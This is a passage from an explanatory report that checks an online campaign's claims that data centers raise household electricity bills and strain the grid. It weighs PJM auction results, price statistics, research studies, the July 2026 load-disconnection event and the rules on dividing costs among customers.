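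This calculation simplifies several things. PJM charges for capacity in discounted megawatts, and for 2027/28 it required 0.926 MW of these for each megawatt of forecast peak demand, which would reduce the $30 to about $28 before local adjustments. Customers also pay a slightly different price from the one sellers receive. Calpine Solutions (2025), an electricity supplier, put the customer price at $333.69 for that year. A small apartment may use half as much at the peak as this household, and a large house with electric heating or several air conditioners may use much more.

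The $16.4 billion is not what customers actually pay, because suppliers with their own power plants or long-term contracts do not pay the auction price. The effect on customers also depends on state rules. A 1999 law made New Jersey's utilities separate power generation from the rest of their business, and the companies that supply electricity there have bought nearly all their capacity in PJM's auctions, according to Lahvis and colleagues. The state's households are therefore fully exposed to the auction price. Average bills there rose 17 to 20 percent in 2025, partly because of the capacity price.

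When it announced the auction for 2026/27, PJM (2025) expected the result to raise some customers' bills by only 1.5 to 5 percent, and thought that bills in areas such as Baltimore might even fall. The example's $5.40 increase is within that range for monthly bills from $108 to $360. But PJM's estimate covers only the second step, from a price that was already high. For the first step, the utility company FirstEnergy predicted that its customers' bills would rise by 11 to 20 percent, according to Utility Dive. The example's $22 increase fits that range for a household that had been paying between $110 and $200 a month. Someone could therefore play down the effect of capacity prices by quoting PJM's estimate, or play it up by quoting FirstEnergy's, and be accurate either way.

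The dates are the weakest part of the campaign's story. The auction in the posts covers the twelve months from 1 June 2027, so nobody was paying its price in January 2026. The operators may have taken their timing from the local press. The Southern Maryland Chronicle's headline, *PJM capacity auction signals higher electricity costs in 2026* (2025), puts the increase a year too early, although the article gives the correct delivery year. A family in PJM's region with an unusually high electricity bill in January 2026 may well have been paying more because of data centers, but through the price that PJM had set in July 2024.

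## Higher bills: the evidence across the United States

The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) forecasts that American households will pay an average of 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2026, up 5.8 percent from 2025 (*Short-Term Energy Outlook*, 2026, November forecast). They paid 16.5 cents in 2024 and 17.2 cents in 2025. The agency expects a smaller increase of 2.7 percent in 2027.

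Electricity prices have recently risen faster than consumer prices overall. In the twelve months to August 2026, electricity prices rose 3.8 percent and all consumer prices 3.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). A 27.4 percent rise in gasoline prices pushed up the overall figure, which was 2.4 percent without food and energy. The gap was wider a year earlier, when electricity prices rose 5.1 percent and all prices about 3 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Energy costs and electricity prices continue to soar* (2025).

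October 2026 has no twelve-month figure because a government shutdown interrupted the bureau's data collection in October 2025, according to *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (Cameron, 2026). The index in the St. Louis Fed's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026) barely changed from June to September, then rose 0.9 percent in October.

Over longer periods, whether electricity prices have outpaced inflation depends on the dates compared. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, report that electricity rates grew 5.2 percent a year from 2021 to 2024, slightly less than the 5.8 percent for core consumer prices. But the consumer group PowerLines found that residential electricity costs had risen nearly 30 percent since 2021, "significantly outpacing inflation", according to EUCI, which runs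 courses for the power industry.

Electricity bills can rise by a smaller percentage than prices if people use less. In the Pacific states, the average summer price rose by 36 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to the May 2026 edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook*. Households used 14 percent less electricity, so their average monthly summer bill rose by only 16 percent, from $141 to $164.

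None of these figures shows why prices rose. The campaign's posts linked to news about PJM, whose region has about a fifth of the country's people. But a comment saying that data centers make ordinary families pay more sounds like a claim about the whole country.

### How new demand can raise or lower the price

A data center adds costs, but it also helps pay existing ones. Utilities have to pay for their poles, wires and power plants however much electricity they sell. If a large new customer needs little new equipment, the utility can spread those fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours, and the average price falls. If the utility has to build expensive plants and lines, or run costlier generators, the average price can rise.

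Suppose a small utility sells 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, all to households. Its fixed costs are $8 million a year, and generating each kilowatt-hour costs another 8 cents. A data center then starts buying 25 million kilowatt-hours a year. In the first case, the utility has plenty of spare capacity and needs only a new connection costing $500,000 a year. In the second, it needs a new plant and line costing $2.5 million a year, and tight supply raises the cost of energy to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour for everyone.

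| | Before the data center | With spare capacity | With tight supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sold | 100 million kWh | 125 million kWh | 125 million kWh |
| Fixed costs | $8 million | $8.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Energy costs | $8 million | $10 million | $11.25 million |
| Total | $16 million | $18.5 million | $21.75 million |
| Average price | 16 cents | 14.8 cents | 17.4 cents |

The outcome depends on whether each extra kilowatt-hour costs more or less than the old average of 16 cents. Serving the data center costs $2.5 million, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, when there is spare capacity, and $5.75 million, or 23 cents per kilowatt-hour, when supply is tight.

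Household prices can rise even when the average price falls. If the data center in the first case negotiated a price of 8 cents, it would pay $2 million of the $18.5 million, leaving households to pay the other $16.5 million. Their price would rise to 16.5 cents. Household prices therefore also depend on cost allocation, the rules for dividing costs among customers.

Watten and colleagues derive much the same condition from a formal model. As long as nothing prevents utilities from building, new demand lowers the average price if the cost of generating one more unit, plus the cost of keeping enough capacity in reserve, is below the current average. They think this has been true nearly everywhere in the United States. New plants have often been cheaper per unit than old ones, and much of what customers pay is for existing equipment.

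The assumption about building matters a great deal, but it looks doubtful in PJM, where even prices at the cap have attracted little new capacity.

### What happened before 2025

Until recently, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew than in other states. This is a main finding of research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center in California. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, compares price trends across states and considers demand alongside natural gas, storms, wildfires, solar and wind power, and state requirements to buy renewable energy.

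The consultancy Brattle contributed to a related report by the laboratory in 2025 and to an update in 2026. Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) describes the updated findings as largely consistent with the earlier ones.

The spreading of fixed costs could explain this pattern, but so could companies' choice of location. Companies building data centers look for cheap electricity. If they pick states where prices are likely to stay low, those states will have both more data centers and smaller price increases, even if the data centers do nothing to hold prices down.

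Watten and colleagues tried to get around this problem. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities. They used data on 48 states from 2015 to 2024 and looked for something that influenced where companies built data centers but had no other connection to electricity prices, and they chose the 1947 interstate highway plan. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow highways, so states with more planned highway have tended to attract more data centers. The researchers also adjusted for each state's population and economic output, since highways may have affected both.

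Their main estimate is that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 percent. They calculate that the growth in capacity between 2019 and 2024 reduced the average household's rate by 6 percent.

The evidence that data centers did not raise prices in those years is stronger than the evidence for a 6 percent cut. The highway plan predicts data center construction fairly weakly over the full ten years, although a statistical test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a price increase. When the researchers used only the years 2019 to 2024, the highways predicted construction better, but the estimated effect halved. Applied to the same growth in capacity, the smaller estimate gives a price cut of less than 3 percent. Simple comparisons that did not use the highways and a test of year-to-year changes both gave effects close to zero.

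The method also assumes that highways affected electricity prices only through population, the economy and data centers, which nobody can fully check. A state with a lot of highway may differ from its neighbors in other ways that matter to a utility, such as how far apart its customers live.

Comparing states is also a poor way to find the effect that the campaign described. PJM's capacity price is regional, so a data center in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey. If prices rise in both states, comparing them will not reveal the cause. Watten and colleagues looked for effects on neighboring states and found none that were statistically significant, but the highway plan had almost no predictive power in that test.

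Their other evidence more directly supports the idea that higher sales spread fixed costs. At large utilities, generation and network costs rose more slowly than sales. Within states, a 10 percent increase in sales to businesses was associated with about 1 percent less revenue from households for the same household use. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that households everywhere have been subsidising large customers, but it is an average across states, so households in some states may have been doing so.

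The data end in 2024, before PJM's first large increase in capacity prices reached customers. Watten and colleagues warn that supply problems could reverse their result, citing a backlog of gas turbine orders, transformer shortages, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects.

### What could happen in Texas

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied what much faster growth might do in Texas in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*. They used 371 data center projects that companies had announced there, with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. For comparison, Watten and colleagues counted 21.3 gigawatts of data center capacity added in the whole country between 2015 and 2024.

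The researchers placed each project at its reported location in a model of the Texas grid. They then used the model to calculate which new power plants, batteries and lines could serve the projects at the lowest cost, how wholesale prices would change, and how much of the expense would reach households.

With 2023 weather, household electricity costs in Texas from May to October rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a family that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices accounted for 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. With weather from other years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. Texas has no capacity auction, so data centers can raise household bills even without one.

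In the same model, the increase for households grew from 1.64 to 1.87 cents when the researchers left data centers out of the group of customers who share transmission costs. Sharing those fixed costs with data centers helped households, but much less than higher wholesale prices hurt them.

Location matters too. When the model allowed companies to build gas plants next to the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. Without any new plants or lines, 5 gigawatts of new demand near Houston would leave a small amount of electricity demand unmet. The same demand at Childress, a small town in the north of the state, would leave more than 500 times as much unmet.

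These figures depend on companies building everything they have announced, which seems unlikely. But building less would not reduce the effect in proportion. With a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase was 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents with the full demand.

### The 267 percent figure

The best-known number in this argument comes from a September 2025 Bloomberg analysis. Bloomberg studied wholesale electricity prices at tens of thousands of places across the country and found that prices at some places near data centers were up to 267 percent higher than five years earlier, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025).

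An increase of 267 percent means the price became 3.67 times as high. This was the largest increase Bloomberg found, and it came from comparing single months. The starting point was also unusually low because in 2020 the pandemic had reduced demand for electricity and natural gas was very cheap.

The figure describes wholesale prices, not household bills. Wholesale prices vary by location because power lines can carry only so much electricity, and a place may have very high prices for a while when the lines supplying it are full. Most households pay a rate that their utility sets for a much larger area and for months at a time, and wholesale power is only part of that rate.

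Suppose a household pays 2 cents per kilowatt-hour for wholesale electricity and 10 cents for everything else. If the wholesale price rises by 267 percent, to 7.3 cents, and the household pays all of the increase, its total rises from 12 to 17.3 cents. That is a large increase, about 45 percent, but much smaller than the increase in the wholesale price.

The figure also does not separate the effect of data centers from other reasons for higher prices in the same places. A map can show that prices rose near data centers, but measuring how much the data centers contributed requires an estimate of what prices there would have been without them.

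Press coverage sometimes lost these distinctions. The Tom's Hardware headline *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring* correctly refers to "some" wholesale prices and "up to" 267 percent. But the article then moves straight to residents who struggle to pay their daily bills, so a reader could easily conclude that those residents' bills had more than tripled.

### Other reasons for higher bills

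California had the largest percentage increase in household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024 but little data center growth relative to its electricity demand. Average prices rose nearly 40 percent from 2021 to 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, according to research that Watten and colleagues cite. Utilities there have paid for fire damage and for making their lines less likely to start fires, and they recover much of this money from customers. Storms raise bills in other states too, because utilities may charge customers over several years for rebuilding lines after a hurricane.

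Network spending is also rising for ordinary reasons, such as replacing old equipment. State regulators approved rate increases worth $4.4 billion in 2022 and $9.7 billion in 2023, and utilities had requests for another $14 billion pending at the start of 2026, according to S&P Global figures quoted by EUCI.

Natural gas can change prices much faster. Gas plants generate about 40 percent of the country's electricity, and they often set the wholesale price. The main American benchmark price for gas was 88.5 percent higher in November 2025 than a year earlier, Utility Dive reported. But gas cannot explain every price increase. The EIA expects household electricity prices to rise in 2027, even though it expects power plants to pay 19 percent less for gas that year.

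Some of these causes overlap with demand from data centers. The trade publication Facilities Dive quotes an EIA outlook in which household prices rise fastest along the East Coast, by as much as 7 percent a year. Utilities there blamed fuel prices and the cost of strengthening the transmission grid to withstand extreme weather and "to accommodate rising power demand". A new line may serve both purposes, so nobody can say exactly how much of its cost is due to data centers.

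### Virginia and Quincy

Defenders of data centers often point to places that have many of them but no unusual rise in prices. Virginia was long the best example. Data centers use more than 20 percent of the state's electricity, yet Watten and colleagues show that household prices there rose at about the average rate between 2015 and 2024.

Virginia is a less convincing example now. In February 2026, utilities' revenue per kilowatt-hour there was 26.3 percent higher than a year earlier, the largest increase of any state, according to federal data reported by EUCI. One winter month may be misleading, because cold weather and fuel charges can raise prices temporarily. But anyone who bases an argument on Virginia's prices up to 2024 should also mention the later increase.

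Quincy, a small farming town in Washington state, has a large cluster of data centers and very cheap electricity. Microsoft began operating there in 2007, and other companies followed. The publicly owned local utility, the Grant County Public Utility District, has two large hydroelectric dams on the Columbia River.

Low electricity prices in Quincy are poor evidence that data centers keep prices down. Power was already cheap there before the data centers arrived, and that was one of the main reasons the companies chose Quincy. The neighboring counties of Chelan and Douglas also own dams on the Columbia and have very low rates, with far fewer data centers.

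Quincy does show that a town can host many data centers and still have cheap electricity. A utility with more hydropower than its residents need can sell the surplus to data centers and use the income to help pay for its dams and lines. The residents gain if the data centers pay more than the utility could earn by selling that power elsewhere.

But once local demand exceeds the dams' output, the utility has to buy power or build new plants, which will probably cost more than its old dams. Few American towns have surplus hydropower. A household in Ohio or Maryland gets its electricity from a regional market with far less to spare, so Quincy's experience is a poor guide to that household's bill.

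### Where the claim holds

The claim that data centers raise household bills is best supported in the PJM region from June 2025 onward, when customers began paying the first of the very high capacity prices. The price data fit that timing. In November 2025, the average US residential price was 5.5 percent higher than a year earlier, Utility Dive reported. Average electricity rates rose most in Washington, DC, Pennsylvania and Ohio, where PJM runs the grid, with increases of 25.9, 20.3 and 18.6 percent respectively.

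Data centers explain only part of these increases. E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* reports that the total cost of wholesale power in the region rose from $77.78 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2025 to $136.53 a year later. The headline attributes the whole rise to data centers, but the extra $12.5 billion for capacity in 2025/26, spread over the region's annual electricity use, comes to only about $15 per megawatt-hour, or roughly a quarter of the rise. Much of the rest must have come from the price of energy, which also depends on gas and the weather. Data centers probably raised that price too, because power plants have to generate more electricity to supply them, but the total does not show by how much.

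The claim that data centers raise household electricity bills was not generally true before 2025. Prices rose most in California, for reasons other than data centers, and they usually rose less than average in states with growing demand. Data centers may even have slightly lowered a household's bill if its utility had spare capacity and charged them enough.

It is uncertain whether data centers have raised electricity bills across the country as a whole since 2025. Average prices have risen somewhat faster than inflation while data centers have grown quickly, but gas prices and network spending have changed at the same time. The best estimates cover earlier years, when supply was easier to find. People in Pennsylvania who blamed data centers for higher bills in January 2026 had good evidence for at least part of the increase. In California, wildfire costs were probably the main reason bills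 had risen.

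## A strained grid: what the warnings say

X's summary of the posts included the claim that data centers strain the power grid. "Strain" is an informal term that could describe several real problems. A region may have too few power plants to meet demand on its hottest or coldest days. It may have enough plants but too few lines to carry the electricity where people need it. A group of data centers may stop drawing power, or start again, faster than operators can adjust the supply. Officials have warned about all three, but the news stories the accounts linked to were about a shortage of power plants.

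### Measuring a shortage of power plants

American grid operators usually accept a small risk of running short of power, because eliminating it would mean paying for plants that almost never ran. They aim for shortages on no more than one day in ten years on average, counting a day with a twenty-minute shortage the same as a day with a ten-hour one. During a shortage, the operator tells utilities to cut off some customers to keep the whole system from collapsing. The standard excludes power cuts caused by storms that bring down local lines, which are most of the cuts people experience.

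A reserve margin is the generating capacity beyond expected peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. A system with 120 MW of capacity and an expected peak of 100 MW has a margin of 20 percent.

PJM's target margin for 2027/28 was also 20 percent. Its forecast peak was about 164,600 MW, so it needed roughly 197,500 MW of full plant capacity. PJM discounts that capacity for breakdowns and fuel shortages, which brought the reliability requirement to 152,400 MW. The auction fell 6,623 MW short of that requirement. Before the discounts, the shortfall equals about 8,600 MW, or 5.2 percent of the forecast peak, so the margin was 14.8 percent.

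| Delivery year | Reliability requirement | Capacity secured | Shortfall | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027/28 | 152,400 MW | 145,777 MW | 6,623 MW | 14.8% |
| 2028/29 | 156,013 MW | 149,182 MW | 6,831 MW | 14.7% |

PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) gives a slightly smaller shortfall of 6,517 MW for the first of these years, because it subtracts demand from customers who have agreed to use less when prices rise. It also gives a margin of 14.4 percent.

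The PJM region as a whole had never fallen short of its requirement before these two auctions. PJM secured about 3,400 MW more in the second auction, but little of this came from new plants. PJM had raised its estimate of how dependable gas plants are, and some plants that had stayed out of the first auction took part. Meanwhile, the requirement rose by about 3,600 MW.

PJM said a shortfall means operating with "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk", but "does not necessarily mean" it will be unable to serve demand. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, compared the first shortfall to the electricity use of a city the size of Philadelphia, according to WHYY's *Pa., N.J. and Del. could see increased risk of power outages*. He found it "a little bit scary" and an immediate concern, but did not think the region was in a reliability crisis.

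Some advocates were less careful. The Natural Resources Defense Council's statement *For the First Time in History, PJM Auction Fails* put the result 5.2 percent below what PJM needed "to guarantee reliability", although no reserve margin can guarantee that.

### Why PJM ran short

PJM must investigate when it misses its target by more than one percentage point. In its February 2026 report, PJM identified growth in forecast demand, which it attributes to data centers, as the primary driver of the shortage. Data centers already use more than 7 percent of the region's electricity, and over 90 percent of their demand is continuous. A very large data center can start drawing power within 12 to 18 months, but a gas turbine or large transformer now takes three to four years to arrive, up from 18 months.

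The region also had little capacity to spare when the growth began. Plants with a combined capacity of about 54 gigawatts closed between 2011 and 2023. This caused little trouble at the time, because demand was flat and new gas plants were replacing old coal plants. The surplus was gone by 2024, when PJM sharply raised its demand forecast.

Many planned replacements were never built. Since 2020, developers have ended connection agreements for about 24 gigawatts of projects, more than half of it gas. Between 2023 and 2025, permits accounted for 29 percent of the causes PJM recorded for changes to projects' construction dates.

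PJM was investigating its own auction, and the report is favorable about its process for connecting new plants, arguing that reforms are working and that the main obstacles are now elsewhere. But it acknowledges that a plant due to open by June 2027 would probably have applied for a connection between 2015 and 2021, under the old, slower process. The reforms therefore came too late for this auction, though they may help later ones. NRDC's Tom Rutigliano included PJM's connection queue among the causes of the shortage.

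The report also cites the price cap as a cause, since it may have led some sellers to consider neighboring regions. But PJM rejected only about 810 MW of offers for exceeding the cap, and accepting them all would have closed about an eighth of the gap.

Winter is a further concern because PJM expects winter peaks to grow faster than summer ones. Winter peaks often come around dawn, when solar panels produce little, so adding solar power would help much less then than on a July afternoon. Rutigliano also pointed to gas and coal plants that fail in winter storms.

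### Too few lines

A region can have idle power plants in one place and a shortage in another. Surplus power in Illinois does not help a household in Maryland if the lines cannot carry it there. Utility Dive quoted Clara Summers of the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, as saying that energy prices in northern Illinois fell below zero last winter because the lines could not carry surplus power away.

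Northern Virginia, by contrast, has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and much of their electricity has to come from elsewhere. In February 2026, PJM approved $11.8 billion of transmission projects, including $4.8 billion for Dominion, the local utility (Jaffe, 2026, *PJM approves $11.8 billion transmission plan to serve growing load*). Some of the money is for other purposes, such as moving more power toward the east of the region.

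### When data centers suddenly disconnect

Data centers can also disturb the grid by disconnecting from it. Their operators set equipment to switch to backup power when the grid's voltage moves outside a chosen range, which can happen after a short circuit on a distant line. If many data centers switch at once, demand drops while power plants keep producing, so voltage and frequency rise. American grid operators hold frequency near 60 cycles per second. Large swings in voltage or frequency can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

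According to PJM, about 1,500 MW of load in Dominion's area disconnected in this way on 10 July 2024, and a similar amount on 17 February 2025. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated the 2024 event. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia (2026) treats that event as a precedent for the much larger one two years later.

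That event began at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a wire pulled loose from its fitting on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, published with Wharton (2026) in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, the fitting had probably overheated because someone had tightened its bolts incorrectly. Protective equipment cut off the line within a twentieth of a second. It then tried several times to switch the line back on, as designed.

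During these attempts, data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to their own generators. The voltage rose, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW followed. Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a net drop of nearly 4 percent. Operators reduced generation, brought down the voltage, and corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, less than the thirty the rules allow. The data centers returned within half an hour. If they had all returned at once, PJM would have immediately needed nearly 4,000 MW of additional supply.

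PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. But Bob Marshall, whose company Ting Labs has a network of voltage sensors, said customers in northern Virginia had reported flickering lights and strange noises from air conditioners and refrigerators. The disturbance reached as far as Chicago, according to *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026).

The line fault was ordinary, and PJM's equipment handled it normally. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centers were too sensitive to changes in voltage and "should not disconnect from the grid." PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar farms, which also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. This kind of strain is probably easier to fix than a shortage of power plants, because part of the remedy is to change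 settings on existing equipment.

NERC's standards do not yet apply to data centers. Before the summer, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, warning that large computing sites can behave differently from traditional users of electricity, according to the Pennsylvania radio station WDAD. Six days before the July event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves PJM's rules, ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for such sites by the end of 2026. These will cover connection requirements and technical data. NERC expects to add rules on staying connected through a disturbance in 2027.

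PJM does not want to wait, so in September it proposed its own requirement that existing and future data centers stay connected through ordinary faults. David Souder, who heads PJM's system operations, told a committee that "this type of operation is unsustainable" (PJM, 2026).

### The summer of 2026

In May, PJM (2026) expected adequate reserves for the summer unless there was extreme heat or plants performed unusually poorly. Both happened on 2 July. Temperatures reached 102 degrees Fahrenheit in Baltimore and 101 in Washington and Philadelphia. Breakdowns took 18,100 MW of generation offline, compared with a seasonal norm of 12,800 MW.

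*Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) reports that demand peaked at 162,713 MW. Demand would have reached 168,158 MW, above the 2006 record of 165,563 MW, if PJM had not called on customers who are paid to cut their use.

According to WDAD's figures from before the summer, PJM had about 180,200 MW of generation and 7,800 MW of contracted demand cuts, together about 20 percent more than its expected peak of 156,400 MW. Subtracting the breakdowns leaves 169,900 MW to meet demand of 168,158 MW. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a comfortable margin can nearly disappear in one afternoon. With a margin of 14.8 percent, PJM would have started the day with about 8,500 MW less.

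PJM still had other options. It limited exports to its western neighbor. The Department of Energy allowed some plants to exceed their environmental limits and let PJM order data centers onto backup generators if homes would otherwise lose power. That evening, partly because of limits on transmission lines, PJM warned large customers in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas to be ready to switch to generators at fifteen minutes' notice, but it never gave the order. No customers lost power because of a shortage, according to Hanson's *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, an account from ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability in much of PJM's region.

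Air conditioning was the main reason for the peak, and the new record was only 1.6 percent above the one from twenty years earlier. But data centers run day and night, so they raise the base that demand climbs from on a hot afternoon. "It really is like a rising sea level," PJM's Christopher Pilong told FERC in October, according to PJM (2026).

Constant demand also makes maintenance harder. Owners usually take plants and lines out of service in spring and fall, when people use less electricity. Unusual warmth from 12 to 14 October forced PJM to use emergency procedures while some of this equipment was offline. Pilong said this would not have happened two or three years ago.

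Other grids were under less strain over the summer. Demand in Texas reached a record 91.3 gigawatts on 22 July, up from 85.5 gigawatts in 2023, yet energy prices stayed low, partly because of new solar farms, according to S&P Global's *Triple-digit high temperatures boost Texas power grid to new peakload records* (2026). Growing demand does not have to cause a shortage where developers can build power plants quickly.

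### Will the data centers arrive?

The strongest reason to doubt the warnings is that they depend on forecasts of demand from data centers that may never open. Developers often look for the fastest connection, so they may apply to several utilities for a single data center. Other requests come from speculators who have land but no tenant. Each request can look like new demand unless someone checks for duplicates and asks for proof of financing.

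Mark Christie, a former chair of FERC, said Dominion had requests to connect 70 gigawatts of data center load. Adding that load during July's heat wave would have left the region "nowhere near meeting demand", he said in E&E News' *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*. But the record for total demand in Dominion's zone is 25.2 gigawatts. PJM's board forecasts about 70 gigawatts of new large-load demand across its entire region by 2038, according to National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026). So PJM does not expect every request at Dominion to become a data center.

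The same problem affects a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, which DiGangi (2026) reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*. In the study's worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year, over a hundred times the accepted risk. This scenario shows what could happen if data centers kept arriving and supply failed to keep up, without predicting that this will happen.

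PJM's auction forecasts look only a few years ahead and are much less extreme. The data center demand they include grew by about 13,500 MW between 2025/26 and 2028/29. Removing about 7,400 MW, more than half of that growth, would have eliminated the 2028/29 shortfall. Canceling a few projects would not have been enough.

Much of the growth has already happened. Nine of the ten highest daily peaks in Dominion's zone occurred between December 2025 and July 2026. Six of the ten were in winter, so air conditioning cannot explain them all. The data centers that disconnected on 22 July were already drawing power from the grid.

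PJM plans to improve its forecasts and have states and outside experts review them, according to *PJM Reforms In Progress* (2026). Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Department of Energy in October urged continuous tracking of whether each project opens, is delayed, is scaled back or fails. Such tracking would not add to the power supply, but it would make it harder to mistake projects that may never be built for future demand.

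### Data centers that can cut their use

The region needs its full reserve for only a small part of the year. If a data center can use less at those times, PJM can serve it with less new capacity. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, FERC ordered rules that let a data center beside a power plant reserve a fixed amount of power from the grid, and PJM buys capacity only for that amount. A 100 MW data center that reserved 20 MW would add 20 MW to the demand PJM had to cover.

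Operators could also delay some computing jobs, move them elsewhere, or run their own generators. PJM is testing flexible computing with Emerald AI and several data centers, but in February it wrote that the industry still had to show how much AI computing could be flexible. Customers also sold PJM less demand reduction in its latest auction, where the total fell by 277 MW to 7,365 MW.

In the disconnection on 22 July, data centers drawing nearly 4,000 MW, more than half of either auction shortfall, switched to their own generators within about two minutes. This unplanned switch disturbed the grid, but a planned one could help it just as much in an emergency. The switch lasted only half an hour, so it does not prove that the generators could replace power plants for days. Running them through a long heat wave takes fuel and may breach pollution limits.

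### Connect and Manage

PJM's "Connect and Manage" proposal would have let a new data center connect to the grid before the region had enough supply for it. The owner would have had to contract for new capacity, take part in PJM's planned backstop purchase of new supply, or accept that PJM could make the data center cut its power use when the grid was short, to protect other customers.

The market monitor had favored a stricter rule that would make large loads wait in a queue until there were enough power plants and lines to serve them. FERC denied the monitor's November 2025 complaint, according to RTO Insider. A queue would protect existing customers more reliably, but a data center with good backup generators could wait years for capacity it seldom needed.

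FERC agreed that PJM's existing rules had gaps. On 18 June 2026, it required PJM to address how it handles large loads. It also suggested that a new site with a peak of at least 50 MW should generally count as a large load, subject to other conditions (FERC, 2026).

On 9 October, however, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, finding that its provisions for curtailing large loads intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM could have cut power to one data center while sparing an otherwise identical neighbor that had arranged new generation. This difference in treatment was meant to give owners a reason to bring new supply, but it also made the plan legally vulnerable.

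On 16 November, PJM filed a new proposal to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. This could reveal sooner whether a planned data center would need more electricity than the nearby supply can provide. FERC has yet to rule on the proposal, so PJM still lacks the authority it sought in Connect and Manage.

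### How the campaign's claim compares

When the accounts claimed in January 2026 that data centers strain the grid, they were close to the official view. PJM had just missed its reliability target and attributed nearly all the growth in forecast demand to data centers. In February, PJM wrote that the adequacy of its supply was "under significant stress". WHYY's headline about a higher risk of power outages was at least as alarming as anything in the published descriptions of the posts.

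The claim was weaker if it meant that data centers were already causing blackouts. The shortfall was forecast for a future year, and much of the demand behind it was expected to come from data centers that had not yet opened. As with prices, the campaign also left out the problems with supply.

The operators also seem to have missed a better example, a problem that data centers had already caused. By January, data centers in northern Virginia had twice dropped about 1,500 MW of demand without warning, and NERC had investigated the first case. None of the published posts or summaries mentions this problem. The accounts apparently followed news about the auction, so they repeated a warning about 2027 instead.

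## Who pays and who profits

The cartoons on X showed data center operators getting rich while families opened their electricity bills. Operators buy electricity and pay for capacity, as other customers do. At the 2027/28 capacity price, a data center that draws 100 MW at the peak would pay about $12 million a year. But families may still be subsidizing operators if the operators pay less than the costs they cause, which depends on how regulators divide shared costs (cost allocation).

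### Who receives the capacity money

Owners of existing power plants will receive most of the $16.4 billion from PJM's capacity auction for 2028/29. Gas plants provided 46 percent of the capacity, nuclear plants 20 percent and coal plants 18 percent, according to PJM. Another 5 percent came from customers who promised to cut their use in an emergency, which data centers can also be paid to do. New plants and upgrades to old ones made up 525 MW of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought, and their owners will receive about $62 million.

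A nuclear plant from the 1980s costs no more to run when a data center opens nearby, so most of a price increase is profit for its owner, unless the owner sold the capacity in advance at a fixed price.

Something similar happens when a large employer moves to a small town and its staff rent houses there. Rents rise, so landlords gain and the old tenants pay more. The old tenants are worse off, even though most economists would not say that they subsidise the newcomers, who pay the same rents as everyone else.

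By a rough calculation, data centers add about $4.2 billion to what other PJM customers pay for capacity in 2028/29. The forecast for that year included 21,470 MW of data center demand, about 13 percent of the expected peak. If data centers pay 13 percent of the $16.4 billion capacity cost, other customers pay the remaining $14.3 billion. The market monitor's figures imply that capacity would have cost $10.1 billion without data centers. The true difference will not be exactly $4.2 billion, since some of these data centers may never open and some suppliers own power plants. The extra money goes to the sellers of capacity, and data centers receive almost none of it.

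David Lapp, who represents Maryland's utility customers, thinks data centers should pay for the whole increase. On the day of the December auction, he said, "Residential customers should not be paying for these costs" (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, *Data center power demands again drive record power auction prices*, 2025). The argument for his view is that households did nothing to cause the shortage and can do little to avoid its cost. The argument against it is that every customer's demand contributes to a shortage, including that of a family with a new air conditioner. Utility law also generally forbids charging similar customers different prices without good reason.

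### Dividing a utility's costs

State commissions set the rates that utilities charge. Usually, a utility first adds up its costs and a permitted profit. It then proposes how to divide the total among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories, and sets standard prices for each class. The guiding principle is that each class should pay the costs it causes.

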